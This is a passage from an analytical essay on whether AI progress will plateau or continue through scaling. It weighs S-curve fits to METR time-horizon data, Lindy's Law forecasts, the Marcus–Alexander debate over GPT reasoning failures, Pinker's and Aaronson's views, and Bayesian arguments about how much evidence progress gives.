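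Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits a logistic S-curve to METR's data and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025. By that fit, growth had been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In METR's January figures, the best models from just before and just after that date, o3 and GPT-5, had horizons of about 2 and 3.5 hours, so the fit suggests a ceiling of very roughly 4 to 7 hours.

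The same month, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 12 hours. The lower bound of its interval was 5 hours, so this estimate alone didn't rule out such a ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview made the ceiling much harder to defend, because Naam gives the model's horizon as 4 hours at 80% success, and the horizon at 50% is always longer. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists the forecast first among S-curves that people announced too early.

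The way Ge and his two co-authors fitted their curve may have contributed to the error. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on a five-hour reading is 30 minutes, while an error as large as GPT-4's entire horizon is only 4 minutes. The newest models therefore largely determine the curve, although their readings are the least certain. Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that the different methods make their comparison with METR's fit unfair.

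They also offered a second model, which the spring releases did not refute. It multiplies base ability, from pre-training and basic instruction-following, by reasoning ability, from newer post-training. Each follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The researchers proved that such a product grows exponentially at first, slows as each part approaches its ceiling, and levels off after the last part does. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so only later language models could distinguish the two forecasts.

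OpenAI's data give some support to this model's account of the past. OpenAI has published the pre-training loss of its models, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Base ability may therefore have flattened while reasoning improved. But the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. That would mean base ability was rising again, when under this model it should have levelled off. The evidence is uncertain, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. METR's November finding that some abilities were still growing exponentially is also evidence against a plateau from July, at least on tasks that software can check.

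Ge and his co-authors say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to establish a forecast of their own. The calculation with a 24-hour ceiling supports their point about fragility, but it casts the same doubt on their S-curve and on the title of the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### Testing curves on later models

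A fairer test is to fit each curve to results from older models and see how well it predicts results from newer ones. Epoch AI did this with eight curves and four measures of ability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The researchers fitted each curve to early data, scored its predictions, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

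Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three measures: Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch had only about a year of results on that benchmark from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

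The acceleration is good evidence against the view that progress was already slowing in 2025. It doesn't test whether progress will eventually level off, because none of Epoch's eight curves has a ceiling. Several accelerating curves also predicted about as well as the two lines, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

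The change in the trend coincided with several developments, including reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computing power when models are used. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated progress because the method changed.

Researchers also disagree about what caused a more recent acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because spending is limited by the money available,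 while AI's help could increase as AI improves.

### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

Alexander agrees that the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it. When nobody does, he proposes assuming by default that the trend will last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's Law. He gives the example of a geyser, which is quite likely to erupt within the hour if it last erupted ten minutes ago, whereas if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour would mean that you had happened to arrive at the very end of an extremely long wait.

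The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life. Say the trend has lasted t years and will last T years altogether. The fraction that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than t + s, which is the same as t/T being more than t/(t + s). Since the fraction is uniform, the probability is:

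$$P(\text{ends within } s \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{t}{t+s}$$

Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, so in 2026 the trend is seven years old (t = 7). The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

Setting s equal to t gives 50%, so the median is seven more years. The mean remaining time under this formula is infinite, because a few extremely long-lived trends pull it up without limit. Alexander's statement that a process continues about as long again "on average" is therefore true of the median but not the mean. Squaring the survival probability, t/(t + s), gives a mean of exactly seven years. Squaring would also be correct if progress needed two independent things to continue, such as supplies of data and computing power, and the rule applied to each. The chance of the trend ending within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

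The starting date matters just as much:

| Age of the trend in 2026 | Survival probability | Chance it ends within 2 years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years (from 2019) | t/(t + s) | 22% | 7 years |
| 14 years (from 2012) | t/(t + s) | 12.5% | 14 years |
| 1.5 years (from late 2024) | t/(t + s) | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 7 years (from 2019) | (t/(t + s))² | 40% | 2.9 years |

People who see the trend as the success of neural networks in general might count from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The late-2024 date comes from Epoch's finding about reasoning models. Alexander says to count from the last change in the trend's shape, so this date is hard for him to dismiss. However, the rule doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could be another acceleration, so 57% isn't the chance of a plateau.

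The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People usually ask whether a trend will last only after it has become impressive, which may often happen late in the trend. If so, the rule overestimates how much time is left.

A critic can object more generally that extending a trend without knowing its cause gives weak evidence, because the same arithmetic applies to AI and to a geyser. Alexander replies that the critic still has to make a forecast. In his view, anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of computing power, algorithms and the other inputs, or explain why the default for an unexplained trend doesn't apply. He adds that forecasters who do model the inputs think companies can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years.

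This is a good reply to someone who is sure of a plateau next year but can't explain why. His list of premature S-curves, which also includes forecasts of birth rates and solar power, shows that such confidence can be misplaced. But he chose the examples because they were wrong, so we can't tell from them how often plateau predictions are right. His demand for a model also applies to people who expect the trend to end in AGI. They need to explain what level on the chart would count as AGI, which METR's horizons don't define. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that software can't score.

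### Trends that several technologies carry

Alexander's essay also describes a trend that continued through several technologies. The record for the fastest aircraft rose for decades, first with propellers and then with several generations of jet engine. Each technology improved along an S-curve, slowing as it approached its limits, until a better one replaced it. The smooth line across the tops of these S-curves is called an envelope curve.

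An engineer in the propeller age could have extended the trend in aircraft speeds and correctly predicted much faster aircraft, but she would have been wrong to conclude that bigger and better propellers were enough. Another engineer, who correctly calculated that propellers would never reach those speeds, would have been wrong to conclude that nobody would fly so fast. In the dispute about AI, the claim that scale alone is enough resembles the first mistake, and the claim that progress will soon stop resembles the second.

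A chart may not show when one technique took over from another. Suppose that each new technique lengthens the time horizon tenfold before levelling off, and that the next is ready just as the old one slows. On a logarithmic chart, progress would look like a gentle staircase, which would be hard to tell from a straight line if each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two. A smooth trend is therefore no evidence that progress came without new mechanisms.

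The main source of growth in METR's series has already changed at least once. If OpenAI's loss figures are right, pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, roughly a ninetyfold increase. Reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and better harnesses presumably account for most of that increase. These may be new techniques or more ways of scaling the old one, but network size and the supply of training text can't explain much of the growth.

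Envelope curves also weaken the two-part forecast of a plateau. A product of two S-curves must level off because it has a fixed number of parts, but growth can continue if researchers keep adding new ones. Progress then depends on successors arriving before the existing parts level off, and they can fail to arrive for reasons that have little to do with engineering. By Alexander's account, the last generation of aircraft engines reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough commercial reason or regulatory support to develop a faster one, and the record still stands.

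## The argument from failures that larger models fixed

The best-known argument about scaling was about individual questions, which a chart of average scores doesn't show. Marcus had collected simple problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. In June 2022, Alexander showed that a newer model got most of a sample of them right. In several blog posts, the two then argued about whether this was a reason to expect later models to fix all the remaining failures.

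### Two lists and two reruns

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in the online magazine The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of simple statements to complete. In one prompt, someone put two trophies on a table and added another, and GPT-2 gave a total of five. It also counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one cookie each, and wrote that a person who grew up on Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus admired the model's fluency, but he argued that predicting a sentence isn't the same as interpreting it. GPT-2 correctly predicted that a number would come next, but it hadn't kept track of the trophies.

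He also treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's view that a mind can learn almost everything from experience, because the model began training with no grammar and no notion of space, time or objects. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed, despite enormous amounts of data and money, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

GPT-3 came out a few months later with over a hundred times as many weights. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning, reported the same sorts of mistakes. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

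In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander gave the old prompts to the latest version of GPT-3. It clearly passed five of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, and arguably passed another two. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. He described a cycle in which a new model appears, Marcus finds trivial things it can't do, a bigger model does them, and the critics move on to slightly less trivial things.

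Alexander did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong. Someone might complain that ELIZA, a primitive chatbot from the 1960s, loses track of where it is in a conversation. A better ELIZA could fix that and still be nothing like a human mind. So people might have some quality that GPTs lack, but Marcus's examples hadn't identified it, because the next model could handle most of them.

### What the reruns measured

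Alexander retested only the prompts that an older model had failed, which exaggerates improvement. GPT-3's output is usually partly random, so it can fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. Suppose a model answers each prompt well half the time. Retesting six of its failures on the same model would produce three successes on average, and four or more about a third of the time.

Something like this happened with GPT-3. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published the full log of their 2020 tests, most of which they ran at two settings, one with randomness and one without. At one setting, GPT-3's answer was to saw the door in half, but at the other it was to take the table apart, which they marked as a success. GPT-3 also passed one of two attempts at a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. So the original GPT-3 could already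 solve at least two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed.

The original list had a similar bias. Marcus and Davis designed their prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well. They then recorded 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". Davis described the results in his later collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". Such collections can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is.

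Comparing both models on the whole set is fairer. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 examples through the newer version. Successes rose from 45% to 50%, failures fell from 45% to 40%, and flawed answers stayed at 10%. Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

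Davis and Marcus called this a slight improvement, but 80 examples are too few to show how large it was. Even if every test were independent, the margin of error on the five-point gain would be about 13 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 18. They also graded the answers themselves, knowing which version had produced them. They noticed that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers, which a count of successes doesn't capture.

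Alexander called the newer version of GPT-3 bigger, but Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. If Marcus was right, its successes could have come from that training as well as from scale.

An early test of GPT-3 on Marcus's questions for GPT-2 is better evidence that scale helped. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that GPT-3 handled all of the questions tried by then, after an introduction that said it was talking to Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly. GPT-2 hadn't had that introduction, so the comparison isn't clean. Marcus and Davis had also found that rewording a problem could correct GPT-3's answer. When they turned the grape juice story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly called the juice safe. They objected that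 nobody knows beforehand which wording will work, which is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice. But the success still suggests that GPT-3 had learned something about grape juice.

### The later record

In 2023, a reader of Alexander's post tried all fifteen of its prompts on GPT-4 and reported that it answered every one correctly. The prompts had been online for years by then, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on them. The reader also tried a couple of altered versions and found no difference. The best-known discussions of the prompts mostly reproduced the wrong answers, which would also make copying less likely. A large set of new questions would still have been a better test.

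In early 2025, Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their populations, areas and incomes, and it left some states out. He had used the free version, which ran on GPT-4o. A critic gave the same request to OpenAI's o1 and got all fifty states. This repeated Alexander's cycle, but o1, unlike GPT-4o, was a reasoning model, so its success came partly from a new way of training.

In 2022, Alexander also bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 image generators would be able to combine objects as instructed, for example by drawing a raven with a key in its beak on a particular person's shoulder. Vitor thought that this required an internal model of the world. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) described how he won when a newer generator met the criteria. He acknowledged that very complicated requests still caused trouble, and suggested that further improvement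 might depend on progress in planning and agency.

This record is strong evidence against treating a particular simple mistake as a permanent limit of neural networks. It is weaker evidence about the scale-alone claim, because the training methods changed along with the models. Marcus said in 2025 that his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling up training data would not solve reasoning and hallucinations, and that this still seemed true. He also said that well-known examples are a poor test of general ability because developers can train on them.

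### The argument in premises

Alexander's second post in 2022 made a more general argument:

1. Each GPT has solved more reasoning problems than the one before.
2. Nobody has identified a kind of reasoning problem that no GPT will ever solve.
3. So nothing we know rules out a later GPT that solves all the reasoning problems people can.

He imagined a perfect test containing every reasoning problem one might ask a person. If GPT-2 scored 20% and GPT-3 scored 40%, he asked, why shouldn't some later GPT score 100%? He concluded only that nobody had ruled this out, and he put the chance that reasoning emerges from scaled-up pattern-matching at close to 50-50.

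The premise about progress is true on average, but not for every task. Davis and Marcus pointed out that developers release models that do better on the measures they care about, and that a new model is not guaranteed to keep every ability of the old one. Marcus also cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors that came out during the exchange. Larger models did better on many of its tasks but not on others, and its authors wrote that some progress would "require new approaches, rather than scale alone".

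Even a score that rises with every new model can stay below 100% forever. Suppose that each generation either removes a quarter of its remaining errors or closes a third of the gap to a ceiling of 80%:

| Generation | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 55% | 53% |
| 4 | 66% | 62% |
| 5 | 75% | 68% |
| 11 | 95% | 79% |

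Alexander's two imaginary scores fit both columns exactly, and scores from the next two generations would hardly help to tell the columns apart. In the second column, each model does better than the last even though a fifth of the problems need something that scaling never provides. Steady improvement is therefore no reason to expect 100%. This doesn't refute Alexander, who said only that 100% was possible.

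The premise about unsolved kinds of problems depends on what counts as a kind. If someone lists a hundred three-digit multiplications that a model gets wrong, the next model might get them all right because it has learned to multiply. It might also get them right because the answers appeared in its training text, in which case it may still get most other multiplications wrong. There are about 400,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so testing the model on a few hundred new ones would show which had happened.

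Marcus thought this had happened with GPT-3. He accepted that the model was more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no change in what he considered the underlying problem, its lack of cognitive models of the world. Asking GPT-3 to think step by step was then a popular method, and Davis got it to fail on his first try. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, because a new cow would have to be born.

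Marcus's categories, such as physical reasoning and social reasoning, are harder to test than multiplication because they have no clear boundaries. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. If they tried 500 prompts in a day, a model that failed 40% of them would produce 200 examples, but a model that failed only 2% would still produce ten, which is enough for a critical article. A better measure is the failure rate on questions written by someone who didn't know which ones the model would fail.

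If a whole category of questions required something that scaling can't supply, people should be able to write many new questions in that category that each new generation of models still fails. Nobody had produced such a set when Alexander wrote, but GPT-3 was only two years old, so the lack of one was weak evidence that none was possible.

### Failure at great expense

Marcus complained that Alexander had turned his argument into a claim of proof. He said that, as a scientist, he weighed evidence and suggested directions for research. He argued that researchers had tested scaling with a larger budget than all but a handful of projects in history, so its failures were "evidence (not proof)" that they should consider alternatives. Alexander's post now says that Marcus thinks GPT's failures "provide evidence" for his view, not that they prove it.

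Marcus is right that a failure can be evidence without being proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how well the model should have done if scaling were going to work. We can't infer that from a huge budget, because general intelligence might require a far larger one.

Alexander used the brain as a very rough guide. He said that nobody knows how to compare the brain with a model by parameter count, but gave 100 trillion parameters as an "irresponsible" answer. By that figure, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller. We would expect models that small to reason badly, whether or not a larger one would reason well. This weakens the case for a missing mechanism, but it doesn't show that a network with 100 trillion parameters would succeed.

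The comparison looks better for Marcus if one counts text instead. GPT-3 was trained on far more words than any child hears and still lost track of a few frogs, so it may have lacked something other than experience of words. Alexander could reply that part of the brain's learning happened during evolution, or that children also learn by seeing and touching. With either reply he would admit that people start with or receive something that a text-only network doesn't, though more text might make up for the difference.

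### Children, peasants and chimpanzees

These arguments reflected a disagreement about what a world model is. According to Alexander, Marcus thinks of it as a distinct ability, perhaps with its own brain region, that a system either has or lacks. Alexander thinks that brains start by predicting simple patterns and build up to more abstract ones, and that what people call a world model is the most abstract level of this process. He supported this view with several comparisons.

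Alexander gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. These figures match scores of 11 and 9.5 on the fifteen prompts in his first post, a difference of about one and a half questions. He argued that five-year-olds aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have, and that they do the same things as adults but less well. So getting many of these questions wrong doesn't show that a mechanism is absent.

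That is a fair objection to inferring a missing mechanism from a low score alone. But we can't generalize much from one child, who may also have failed for different reasons than GPT-3 did. A five-year-old may never have heard of Mykonos or hydrochloric acid, whereas GPT-3 had almost certainly read about both. To find out whether they had the same difficulty, we would have to compare their wrong answers to questions about things they both knew.

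Alexander also cited the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who gave reasoning problems to Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had only seen black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander took such answers to mean that people aren't born with an ability to solve abstract logic problems, but build it out of simpler abilities if their culture teaches them to.

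Marcus replied that this argument works only against the idea that an AGI should copy human weaknesses, which he doesn't hold. He is right about the engineering question, since a machine that can't reason about unseen bears is no more useful because some people don't either. The interviews are relevant to the claim about human cognition, but only weakly. The man also said he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear. This is reasoning from a general rule about whom to trust, so he may have been rejecting the exercise rather than failing at it. Even if people have to learn to use logic on unfamiliar facts, they may learn it with innate symbolic machinery.

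Alexander argued from evolution that people can do much more than chimpanzees mainly because an existing kind of brain got bigger. About five million years separate people from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. That was long enough for brains to grow but, he thought, too short for evolution to invent a fundamentally new design. He also noted that when one part of the brain dies, another can often take over, which suggested to him that specialised regions get much of their function from learning rather than from their structure.

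This is the best of his comparisons, because it involves real increases in both size and ability. But elephants and many whales have larger brains than people, so size can't be the whole explanation. Small changes in wiring can also have large effects. More seriously, the ancestral ape's brain may already have contained whatever symbolic machinery people use. In that case, enlarging the brain would produce human reasoning, while enlarging a transformer that lacked the machinery might not. The argument makes it more plausible that scaling can produce new abilities, but it can't show that transformers are the right thing to scale.

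### The forecasts

Alexander's three probabilities for AGI came at the end of a list of five forecasts:

| Alexander's forecast | His probability | Marcus's response | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Basically agreed | True in substance |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old | 66% | "Deep-learning-based" could cover a hybrid with symbols | Testable, but not settled |
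| AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" could also cover a hybrid | Waiting for an agreed AGI |
| It does so without deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | 80% that AI will need symbols | Waiting for an agreed AGI |
| It does so without any further paradigm shift | 40% | 90% that the field needs one | Waiting for an agreed AGI |

A paradigm shift here is roughly a new kind of technique rather than a larger version of the old one. Marcus accepted the last two forecasts as bets and said that this was what the whole argument was about. He compared his 80% for symbols with 34% for Alexander (100% minus 66%). But 10 of those 34 points are for an AGI that doesn't descend from deep learning, and Alexander didn't say how likely such an AGI would be to use symbols.

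By late 2026, only the forecast about better language models has a clear answer. The one about embarrassing errors depends on whether "few or no" allows for rare mistakes that a critic finds after a long search. A comparison with ten-year-olds on new questions could largely settle it. *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, a small prediction market, used a stricter test, which was whether the best models would still fail at any such task at the end of 2026. In September 2025, its traders put the chance that they would at 64%. Alexander could still win if such a task remains, because a model can outperform ten-year-olds on most questions and have one strange weakness.

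The other three forecasts depend on most people agreeing that something is AGI, which hasn't happened yet. Today's models still provide evidence about whether those forecasts may prove right, because developers have added reinforcement learning and program interpreters since 2022. But Alexander and Marcus could disagree about whether either addition was the kind of change they meant.

Aaronson told Marcus that the most important thing he could do was name tasks that GPT-10 would still do poorly if developers added no new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 were just a bigger GPT-3 and could understand whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives, and say when to laugh.

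This is a much better test than a list of old mistakes, because it specifies in advance an ability and how the system must acquire it. But the test may never be run, because developers have changed their methods a great deal since GPT-3. Marcus's offer may therefore not cover a machine that understands films perfectly. He could then be right to withhold his video, and we still wouldn't know whether GPT-3 would have learned to understand films if it had only been made larger.

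A later bet drops the condition about method. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on ten difficult tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

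Forecasters thought Marcus would win, even though they expected AI to do some of the things he had listed. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance, alongside a 99% forecast that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030. The outcome of the bet will therefore be some evidence of how quickly abilities arrive, but not of whether scale alone produced them.

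### Aaronson's tasks and Pinker's mechanisms

Alexander and Marcus both assumed that it makes sense to ask how far a model is from general intelligence. Pinker rejected this assumption in the debate that Aaronson published later that month. Alexander's perfect test would combine every kind of reasoning into one score, but Pinker thought that intelligence was a collection of mechanisms, each doing particular things in particular ways. If so, a rise in the score from 20% to 40% might mean that some mechanisms had improved while others were still absent.

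This also led Pinker to see the tests by Marcus and Davis as experiments on whether human language works like GPT-3, rather than as a benchmark on which they had staked their case. Scientists who test a theory are supposed to look for new ways it might fail, so finding new errors in each new model doesn't unfairly change the standard. As further evidence, Pinker pointed out that a partly trained GPT doesn't produce anything like baby talk, and that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television.

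Pinker's defence works for the scientific question but not for the engineering one. Someone who uses a mistake as evidence that larger models will fail needs to say which mistakes those models will keep making. Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, because he thought huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. But GPT-4 avoided those blunders on the fifteen prompts that Alexander had retested.

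*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) continued the argument a few weeks later. Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". He argued that Superman's flight, X-ray vision and great strength don't come from one thing called superpower that steroids could scale up, even though we can all imagine Superman and would recognise him if we met him. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, using a different technology for each. Pinker thought it would be more useful to study particular methods, such as search and pattern-matching, than to combine them into one quantity.

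Aaronson replied that an AI could do everything important that people do, only better, without having a single quantity called intelligence. We can call aeroplanes and smartphones mere tools because we can still do many things that they can't. He asked whether Pinker thought that machines would never do the rest, that they would take thousands of years, or that they might do it this century and we shouldn't worry. This is a good reply because it replaces an argument about the word "intelligence" with a list of tasks that machines can't yet do, which can get shorter. But a shorter list wouldn't by itself support the scale-alone claim.

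Aaronson had his own reasons to be wary of confident objections to scaling. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes his admission that he "utterly failed to predict" the success of deep learning. He used to think it was stupid to expect human-level AI as soon as computers matched the brain's computing power, because researchers might need centuries to work out how to use it. He was partly right, since researchers did have to invent deep learning methods such as the transformer, but this took much less time than he had feared.

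Aaronson also compared the dispute to the start of the Covid pandemic. In February 2020, many serious people looked for the flaw in any argument that cases would grow exponentially, because the conclusion seemed absurd. A month later, they were asking why nobody had prepared. Aaronson placed his own attitude to AI at about 26 February. He noted that the sceptical attitude is often correct, as it was about many outbreaks that died out. He thought this difference in attitude explained the heated rhetoric better than the forecasts did, because Alexander's and Marcus's probabilities were closer than their language suggested.

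Pinker's demand for mechanisms can also lead to bad forecasts. In 2022 he wrote that people didn't use GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, except to show off what it could do, because it had no way to represent intentions. Within a few years, people were using its successors for all three. Those models may have learned to represent intentions, perhaps when developers trained them to follow instructions, or the tasks may not require this in the way Pinker supposed. He named a mechanism that the tasks seemed to need, but he didn't show that they couldn't be done without it.

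## How much evidence progress gives that scaling will suffice

When a new model solves a problem that the previous one couldn't, the success is some evidence that scaling will be enough for AGI. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the success would be if scaling will be enough than if it won't, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

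### The odds before and after

Let S be the hypothesis that scaling will suffice, N the hypothesis that it won't, and E some progress that we have observed. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

The left side is the odds on S after we have seen the progress, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before we saw it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the progress under S divided by its probability under N.

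In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with even odds that scaling will suffice and thinks that the progress so far was 90% likely if it will and 60% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Years of impressive progress have raised this person's probability by only ten percentage points, because they would have expected most of it either way.

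Now suppose models face a further test that they will pass with probability 70% if scaling suffices and 10% if it doesn't. A pass multiplies the odds that scaling suffices by seven, to 10.5 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. A failure multiplies the odds by 30/90, or a third, and the probability falls to 33%. This one test gives more evidence than all the earlier progress because a pass is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

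The people in the actual debate often didn't disagree in this way. Alexander and Marcus, for example, both expected significantly better language models before 2030, so neither had much reason to change his mind about AGI when those models arrived.

N also covers very different views. Some people expect scaling to stop working soon, while others expect it to go a long way and still fall short. Suppose each of these views starts with half of N's probability:

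| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the observed progress | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Scaling stops early | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Scaling stops late | 25% | 90% | 30% |

The average chance of the progress under N is still 60%, so the probability of S again ends at 60%. A late stop has also become more likely. A critic who switches from predicting an early stop to predicting a late one after a success therefore reasons correctly, as long as the critic also becomes more confident that scaling will suffice.

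### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In the 1950s, researchers programmed computers to translate by looking up words in a dictionary. Within a year or so, many of them thought they would soon have a working translator. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this an illusion. They had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and the "few" that remained were very hard. He coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any early success is a step along a continuous path to the goal.

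Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) answered that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes a version by his brother Stuart, an engineer, in which the climber is a monkey.

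Distance from the moon has a true zero and equal steps, which benchmark scores lack, but it can still be a misleading measure of progress. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the tree with Mount Everest. Someone at the summit is about 0.002% closer to the moon than someone on the beach. A successful climb is equally likely whether or not climbing can get anyone to the moon, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence either way.

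Dreyfus asked whether AI's difficulties lay on a continuum, as when an object gets harder to accelerate as it approaches the speed of light, or reflected a gap, as when someone tries to reach the moon by climbing a tree. He thought there was a gap because digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal games, but not everyday activities whose meaning depends on context, such as using ordinary language.

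Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes a similar argument but identifies more gaps. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one doesn't carry over to the others. He concludes that better benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the requirements. This goes too far, because it is true only if the scores are just as likely when the requirements are unmet as when they are met. Bakshi also makes five predictions about named families of benchmarks and says what results would refute them, so he must think some scores would count as evidence.

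The comparison with the tree also has obvious weaknesses. We know climbing won't reach the moon because trees and the atmosphere both end far below it, but nobody has a comparable theory of the limits of neural networks. Language models have also improved at many seemingly unrelated tasks, such as translating, programming and proving theorems, while a climber gets better only at climbing. And language models have repeatedly surprised people who predicted specific limits. Dreyfus doubted that machines could read ordinary books, play good chess or translate well, and computers now do all three. If systems keep passing the limits that critics predict, the critics should start to wonder whether the comparison is right.

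However, success across many tasks is stronger evidence when the tasks are more independent. Suppose that models do well on ten new benchmarks and that each success has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the successes are independent under each hypothesis, the combined ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58, and even odds that scaling will suffice become a probability of 98%. If all ten benchmarks measure the same thing, the ratio is still 1.5 and the probability is 60%. Real benchmarks presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. For example, developers can train models on both programming and mathematics by checking answers automatically, so success in one makes success in the other less surprising.

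*The Mountaineer's Fallacy* also warns against the opposite mistake of working directly on a problem that nobody yet knows how to approach. Work on neighbouring problems may reveal the real one. Scaled-up language models could help researchers find a missing mechanism this way. That would be progress towards AGI, but it wouldn't support the claim that scale alone will suffice.

### What a right answer shows about how the system found it

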